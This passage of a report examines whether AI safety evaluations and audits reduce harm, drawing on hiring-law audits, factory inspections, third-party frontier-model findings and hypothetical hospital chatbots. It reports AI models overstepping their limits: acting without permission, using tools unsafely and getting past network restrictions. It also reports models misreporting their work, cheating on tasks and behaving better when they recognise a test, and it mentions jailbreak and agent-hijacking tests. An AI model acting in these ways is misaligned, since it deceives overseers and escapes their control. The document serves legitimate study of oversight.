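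The rules also leave a lot to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that they don't specify how the auditor gets access to the software, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An audit can leave out some of the historical data, as long as the report discloses the omission. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list the reliability of the data and the inclusion of different demographic groups among the unsolved problems. They work for a firm that sells audit software, but they collected and studied audits conducted under the law.

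For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had students check 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because some may not have used such software, and an employer largely decides for itself whether its software falls under the law. An applicant who finds no audit report therefore can't tell whether the employer has nothing to audit or is ignoring its duty.

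The city agency responsible for enforcement also had trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the New York State Comptroller's announcement, reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The Comptroller's December 2025 audit of the agency called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor RiskTemplate, reports that the state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the agency had found one.

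The agency promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. If it does, more employers may post audits. But even full compliance would not show whether applicants now get fairer treatment, which neither Wright's count nor the Comptroller's review measured.

Gujarat had a similar gap. About 30% of the factories in the trial filed no audit in a given year, usually claiming that the rule did not apply to them. The new system made the reports more honest but did not significantly increase the number filed, so an inspector who waits for companies to come forward will miss some of those with the most to hide.

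### What the successful inspections had in common

In Gujarat and California, the inspectors went to the site, and the company could not replace them with someone more lenient. In Gujarat, the auditors also knew that another engineer might measure the same chimney ten days later. This made it risky to falsify a record, which answers Power's worry fairly directly.

Someone also knew how to act on what the inspection found and was able to do so. A factory can treat its waste water, and a builder can prop up a trench. The regulator in Gujarat had a record of shutting off factories' utilities, so a bad report was a real threat. The eight-city study suggests that penalties are not always necessary. A nurse who noticed that a surgeon had forgotten the antibiotics could have them given before the first cut, and nobody fined the surgeon.

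These conditions are plausible, but they come from a handful of studies, and researchers and journals are more likely to publish successes than failures. The Gujarat trial can't show which of its four changes mattered. The studies give more reason to distrust an audit that meets none of the conditions than to trust one that meets them all.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Workplace injuries are common enough for researchers to measure whether inspection reduces them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 9.4% fall, a simple comparison of two equal groups would need about 1,700 injuries in the uninspected group. Larger effects take fewer cases to detect, but even if inspection halved a harm, the comparison would need about 50 incidents among uninspected companies. Researchers could not wait for 50 attacks that each kill thousands of people, so they would have to count something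 that comes earlier, such as successful attacks on a safeguard, and show that it predicts the disaster.

Rarity also makes it harder to decide where to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes the US government's Site-Specific Targeting programme, which sends inspectors to workplaces with some of the highest injury rates in the country. A regulator worried about AI-assisted pandemics has no comparable record of past harm to guide its inspections.

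There are also very few frontier developers. The Gujarat trial had 473 factories and dozens of audit firms, while six companies signed the White House Accord. If a regulator picked three of those six at random for inspection, there would be 20 possible choices, so even a result in which all three did better than the other three would happen by chance one time in 20. Researchers could avoid this problem by randomising within companies, for example by choosing at random which test results a second evaluator repeats. They would learn whether repeat tests make the reports more accurate, but not whether inspection makes a whole company safer.

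AI products also change faster than factories. A textile plant's boiler will probably still be there six months after an audit, but a developer may have replaced the model by then. AI is easier to inspect in one respect, though, because a developer can save an old model and let someone run the same test on it years later, whereas smoke has to be measured before it blows away.

Factories in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day. Similarly, a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. The engineers avoided this problem by arriving unannounced, but that doesn't always work for AI evaluators, because a model may recognise a test from its content even if nobody at the company knows it is coming.

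Comparing inspected sites with uninspected ones works best for ordinary harms in everyday use. If several hundred hospitals adopted the same chatbot, a health ministry could inspect a random half of them and have independent pharmacists count the dangerous answers in both groups. There would be enough hospitals to compare, and wrong doses would probably be common enough to count. If the developer updated the chatbot during the trial, both groups would get the update at the same time, so it would not by itself create a difference between them.

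## How can one tell whether an AI safety evaluation does any good?

The most convincing evidence would come from a trial like the health ministry's, which compares harm with and without the evaluation. Nobody can run one for the worst risks of frontier models, because the harms are too rare and the developers too few. But researchers can check whether anyone changes anything after an evaluator reports a problem. If nobody does, the report can't have made the model safer.

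### What companies did about outside findings

Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler looked for such changes in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 18 November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

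| Group | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 | 19% of all findings |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 | |
| Significant findings without a qualifying company response | 154 | 86% of the 179 |
| Adverse findings with documented policy uptake | 40 | 19% of the 211 |
| Adverse findings that led to binding action | 1 | 0.5% of the 211 |

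The researchers counted an empirical finding as adverse if it pointed to a credible safety hazard under the developers' own public safety frameworks, so a company can't easily object that the standard was someone else's. But those frameworks deal mostly with catastrophic risks, so the study probably covers few findings about ordinary harms such as wrong drug doses.

A company's response counted only if the company published a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The measure also had to be proportionate to the risk, which is partly a matter of judgement. Suppose an evaluator reports that the hospital's chatbot recommends dangerous doses when patients misspell a drug's name. An announcement of "improved robustness" would be too vague to count. A new spelling filter would count only if the developer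 wrote that it had built the filter because of the report, and the filter dealt with most of the problem.

The main weakness of the 86% figure is that companies may fix problems without saying so. A developer may not want to show attackers where a flaw was, or give a plaintiff's lawyer proof that it knew about one. Its engineers may also have found the flaw before the outsider's report arrived. The Belfer Center study therefore concludes only that public evidence of companies responding consistently is limited.

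The 86% figure is therefore closer to an upper limit than an estimate of the share of these 179 findings that companies did not act on. Companies acted on 25 of the findings (14%) if they quietly fixed none of the other 154 problems, and on 102 (57%) if they quietly fixed half, so the study does not show that companies ignore 86% of serious warnings.

The choice of reports could also bias the study's result in either direction. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess and release. The study would miss a failure to respond if a company kept a bad finding private and then ignored it, and it would miss a success if the company fixed a flaw during testing and the evaluator left it out of the report.

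Companies' internal records could often show whether a finding led to a fix. For each of the 154 findings, an embedded assessor could check when the company received it, who read it and what the engineers changed afterwards. The assessor would need the access to internal systems, staff and documentation that GovAI proposes. A work order that cites the evaluator's report would be good evidence that the report caused the fix. If the engineers had started work on the fix before the report arrived, the report probably didn't cause it.

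Outsiders could also rerun the original tests on older and newer versions of each model. But newer models often lose old flaws that nobody reported, so an evaluator would need a comparison to estimate the effect of its reports. It could collect 40 minor flaws, report a random 20 immediately, and hold back the other 20 for three months. If the developer had by then fixed 14 of the reported flaws and 5 of the unreported ones, the reports would account for about 9 of the 14 fixes. The evaluator couldn't do this with serious flaws, because delaying those reports would leave people exposed to harm.

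The low figure for binding action also needs careful interpretation. Laws take longer to change than software, and some of the findings were only about three months old when the study appeared. Few governments can order an AI company to act on a test result.

The study also compares evaluation organisations with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends that the AI field adopt their formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, investigates accidents and can't order anyone to make changes, but when it sends the transport secretary a recommendation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days. A similar rule for AI companies would make it much easier to tell whether a company had fixed a problem without announcing it or hadn't fixed it at all, even if the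 rule gave evaluators no other power.

### Cases where something changed

In one of the clearest cases of testing that led to a fix, government testers at CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025. The product operates a web browser and other software for the user. By combining the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, the testers could take control of the session and impersonate the user on other websites about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

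The evaluation almost certainly caused this change, because OpenAI immediately fixed the specific flaws CAISI had reported and credited CAISI. Somebody else might have found the flaws later, so the benefit was preventing whatever harm attackers would have done in the meantime, which nobody can measure.

The UK's AI Security Institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI describes this work as ongoing and separate from any one launch, so the institute can attack a safeguard again after OpenAI has repaired it. OpenAI has an interest in showing that voluntary cooperation works, so the institute's own list of what it reported and what it later found repaired would help.

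The effects of the GAO's covert tests of four chatbots are much harder to determine. All four companies described work to strengthen their safeguards. OpenAI also reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model, which generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), the GAO report did not independently verify this.

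Even if the result is correct, it doesn't show that the GAO caused the improvement. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks to new training techniques, and says its own tests and outside testers confirmed the resistance. Replaying old requests is also an easier test than the original one, because the original investigators could try something else whenever a chatbot refused.

The companies' behaviour around the tests is equally hard to interpret. One company suspended an investigator's account after testing ended, and two others removed parts of the chat histories. The auditors couldn't tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

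The GAO report may have more influence in Congress. Senator Maggie Hassan, the incoming chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, plans an early hearing on AI risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure, MeriTalk reports. But Hassan had requested the audit, so she was already worried. A vote for AI legislation from a senator who had opposed it before reading the report would be better evidence of influence.

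#### The GPT-6.1 Astra release

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks, but it sometimes carried on without asking permission. It also used outside tools when this could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

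OpenAI had other reasons for caution that month. It had paused training after a different model got around network restrictions on 20 September, and that pause alone could have delayed an October launch. But OpenAI later resumed training and still didn't release GPT-6.1, which Jain attributed to faults in that model. The test results were therefore probably the main reason it wasn't released, although OpenAI is the only source for those results.

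Whether users ended up with a safer model is less clear. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. That was between 17 and 47 days after GPT-6.1 would have come out. The blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This resembles one of the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 from release. The section "Blocker Deception" in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) seems to be about the same problem.

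OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 could still be a large improvement on GPT-6.1. OpenAI could show whether it is by publishing all three models' scores on the same tests. Without GPT-6.1's scores, outsiders know that the evaluation stopped one release, but not how much safer the replacement was.

OpenAI also changed GPT-6.2 before release because its tests showed that the model had become easier to jailbreak. The company adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses, although thezvi notes that this only partly solved the problem.

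The Belfer Center study covers only outside evaluations, so it would not count either of these decisions. A developer's own testers can reach the person who approves a launch more easily than an outsider can. But if GPT-6.1 had passed, or if OpenAI had released it despite a bad result, the public might have learned much less about the tests.

### Questions that separate benefit from self-protection

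Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, sell medical chatbots to hospitals. Each pays an outside firm $1 million a year to ask every new version 3,000 questions. Pharmacists mark the answers, a board committee discusses the results, and the company publishes a report. A regulator who checked only that each step took place would give both companies full marks.

| Question | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
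| Could the model have failed? | There is no pass mark, and every version has passed | More than three dangerous answers is a fail, and two of the last nine versions failed |
| Did the company fix the consequence beforehand? | The committee "considers" the results | A failed version doesn't go to hospitals |
| Does anyone know how many faults the test misses? | No | It missed two of ten planted faults |
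| Who must act, and by when? | "Relevant teams", in due course | The head of product, within two weeks |
| Does anyone retest the fix? | Alder says that it has fixed the problem | The outside firm tests again with new questions |
| Does the company publish bad results? | It publishes a summary of strengths | It publishes every result within 30 days |
| Would the money do more elsewhere? | Nobody has asked | The board compares the scheme with other safety spending each year |

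Alder's chatbots may have passed every time because they are excellent or because the test is too easy. A hospital could find out by asking the firm to test an old version that Alder had withdrawn for giving wrong doses. If that version also passed, the test would be useless for finding such faults. The hospital should also ask what Birch's failed versions got wrong, because a company that wanted to look strict could fail a few versions over trivial errors.

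Deciding beforehand what happens if a model fails matters most when a launch is close. Alder's committee can see seven dangerous answers and decide that seven is acceptable because a customer is waiting. Birch could still release a version that failed, but only by breaking its own rule.

OpenAI says it has "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" of models such as Astra. That sounds more like Birch's rule, but outsiders would want to know which results block a model and how often they have done so. Jain's "bar" for GPT-6.1 raises the same questions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

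Finding a fault quickly does little good unless someone acts on it promptly. In the incident of 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but staff took about another two and a half hours to stop the training run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If a named person has to respond by a deadline, nobody needs to work out whose job it is first. Two weeks may be too long for a medical chatbot, so Birch should also let hospitals switch back to the previous version immediately.

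Birch's outside firm uses new questions when it retests because a developer can train a model to answer the old ones. If Birch's chatbot gave the wrong dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, its engineers could correct that answer without fixing the same fault for other blood thinners. The firm should also repeat some of the old questions to make sure the original fault is gone.

Publication is the easiest of these answers for a hospital to check. If every result a company publishes is good, the hospital should ask how many tests the company ran in total. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. Alder might find its summary of strengths useful in a lawsuit or a sales meeting, but a nurse couldn't learn from it which questions not to ask the chatbot.

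#### Whether the money is well spent

A rough calculation with invented figures illustrates how much the follow-up matters. It assumes that each company produces two faulty versions a year, that each faulty version would cause five serious injuries if nobody corrected it, and that Alder's test is as good as Birch's at finding faults.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries a year without the scheme | 10 | 10 |
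| Chance that the test finds the fault | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that somebody then acts | 30% | 95% |
| Chance that the fix works | 50% | 90% |
| Injuries prevented a year | 1.2 | 6.8 |
| Cost per injury prevented | About $833,000 | About $146,000 |

The number of injuries prevented is the product of the first four rows, so a low figure in any of them reduces it. Even if Alder hired a firm that finds every fault, it would prevent only 1.5 injuries a year. *Audit Cards* (2025) similarly argues that audits can work only if the underlying evaluations are rigorous and inform decisions.

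Suppose either company could instead spend its $1 million on pharmacists who read a sample of real conversations, and this would prevent four injuries a year at $250,000 each. Alder should then move its money to the pharmacists or, better, fix its follow-up, while Birch should keep its scheme. If the pharmacists would prevent ten injuries, even Birch's scheme would be the worse use of the money.

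Companies and funders seldom have figures this neat, but they can still compare alternatives. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that incentives favour dramatic tests of new capabilities because alarming results do well with the media, founders and social media users. If he is right, evaluators will get attention more easily for a chatbot that can design a weapon than for a hospital that reads its complaints late. The chatbot may still be the more important problem, but a funder should compare how much each piece of work would reduce harm, and publicity is a poor guide to that.

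These questions are for judging the evaluation, not the chatbot. If Alder has better engineers, its patients may be safer than Birch's even though Alder's evaluation does almost nothing to protect them.

### What an evaluation can do without changing a release

An evaluation can help people outside the companies that develop AI models. Gray Swan's public tracker, for example, measures how often models cheat on the tasks they are given. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. A software company choosing a model to write its code could use those figures even if none of the three developers changed anything in response.

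Gray Swan says it pays for these assessments itself and controls the conclusions. It has also developed 12 safety tests with Nvidia, whose models are among those it ranks. Nvidia has gained little from the connection so far, since its models did badly on both cheating and resistance to hidden malicious instructions.

Governments can learn from testing too. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. The institute began building its testing team in November 2023. If a minister waited for an emergency before hiring people who could test a model, their advice would come too late, or the minister would have to rely on the developer's. An evaluation that doesn't block a model's release can therefore still be worthwhile, as long as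 the staff stay and ministers listen to them.

A written finding can matter in court years later. Suppose an evaluator tells a company in March that its chatbot's filter is easy to get past, and in June somebody uses the chatbot to plan an attack. The company could hardly tell the victims' lawyers that nobody had foreseen the problem. The finding might help the victims' case even if the company had ignored it, and other companies might then take evaluators' reports more seriously.

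Some of the benefit may come before the test. If Birch's engineers know that an outside pharmacist will check their chatbot, they may correct its worst answers first. The evaluator would then find nothing, so there would be nothing for a study like the Belfer Center's to count. Researchers could look for this effect by telling a random half of product teams that an outside test is coming, then secretly testing every team's product the day before it is due.

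Defenders of almost any evaluation could claim benefits like these, so they should have to point to someone who used the results. If the evaluation is meant to inform buyers, a few buyers should be able to say what they bought differently because of it. If it is meant to build government expertise, officials should be able to name advice they could not have given without it. Alder's report would probably fail both tests, because its summary of strengths contains nothing a buyer or an official could use.

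### How a passed test can do harm

A hospital that trusts a passed test may drop other precautions that were protecting its patients. Suppose one chatbot in ten has a fault that would injure 100 patients a year, and that pharmacists who check its answers prevent 90% of those injuries. Before any test, the hospital can expect one injury a year:

0.1 × 100 × 0.1 = 1

Now suppose the chatbot passes a test that catches 80% of faulty chatbots and never fails a sound one. By the same arithmetic as for planted faults, the pass lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 2.2%. If the hospital keeps its pharmacists, it can expect about 0.2 injuries a year. If it removes them because the chatbot passed, it can expect about 2.2 a year, more than twice as many as before the test.

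The test in this example is good, and its result is true. The harm comes from what the hospital does with the result, so the evaluator can't prevent it by improving the test alone. The evaluator could reduce the danger by stating in the report that about one in 45 chatbots that pass is still faulty, and that the result doesn't justify removing other checks.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects more broadly that evaluation organisations start by assuming AI companies may carry on until somebody shows that a particular system is dangerous. The essay argues that this puts the burden of proof on the public, when companies should have to show that their systems are safe. It also quotes the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that its evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety". A test before release may also come too late if, as the essay suggests, the greatest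 risks arise while companies are still developing a model.

The objection is strong wherever governments or companies treat the lack of a bad finding as permission to go ahead. But an evaluator doesn't have to accept that rule. Birch, for instance, has to pass before it can supply a hospital, so the burden of proof is on the company. Getting rid of evaluations would not shift the burden to developers, since in most places they could release their models with less evidence. Critics would also lose bad results that could strengthen their case for stricter rules.

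People can also feel reassured before an evaluator has found anything. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to let evaluators work inside their companies, but Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) rightly distinguishes in its title between access and evidence. Even once evaluators report, it is very difficult to make sure they can learn much from their results about settings other than the ones they tested, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR.

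More evaluation can correct false assurance. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's own biological tests for the High level and slightly better on those for the Critical level, which might suggest that the risk had hardly grown. But thezvi reports that Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements in the model's biological abilities. SecureBio found some improvements and some declines. Nobody can yet say which of the three results is most accurate, but a reader who saw them all would be less likely to feel reassured than one who saw only OpenAI's.

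The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) concluded that evaluations alone can't establish that foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies build products on, are safe in real-world conditions. It recommended using evaluations alongside incident reporting and monitoring after release. Following that recommendation, the hospital in the example would keep its pharmacists and record any dangerous answers they caught. If one came from a chatbot that had passed the evaluation, the hospital could send the case to the evaluator as a new test question.

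No one knows how often a passed test makes people careless about AI, but researchers could measure it. They could give several hundred hospital managers the same description of a chatbot, tell half of them, chosen at random, that it had passed an independent safety evaluation, and ask every manager how many pharmacists they would assign to check its answers. The managers who were told it had passed might be justified in assigning slightly fewer, since a passed test is some evidence of safety. But if many of them assigned none, the evaluator would have good reason to change the wording of its certificate.
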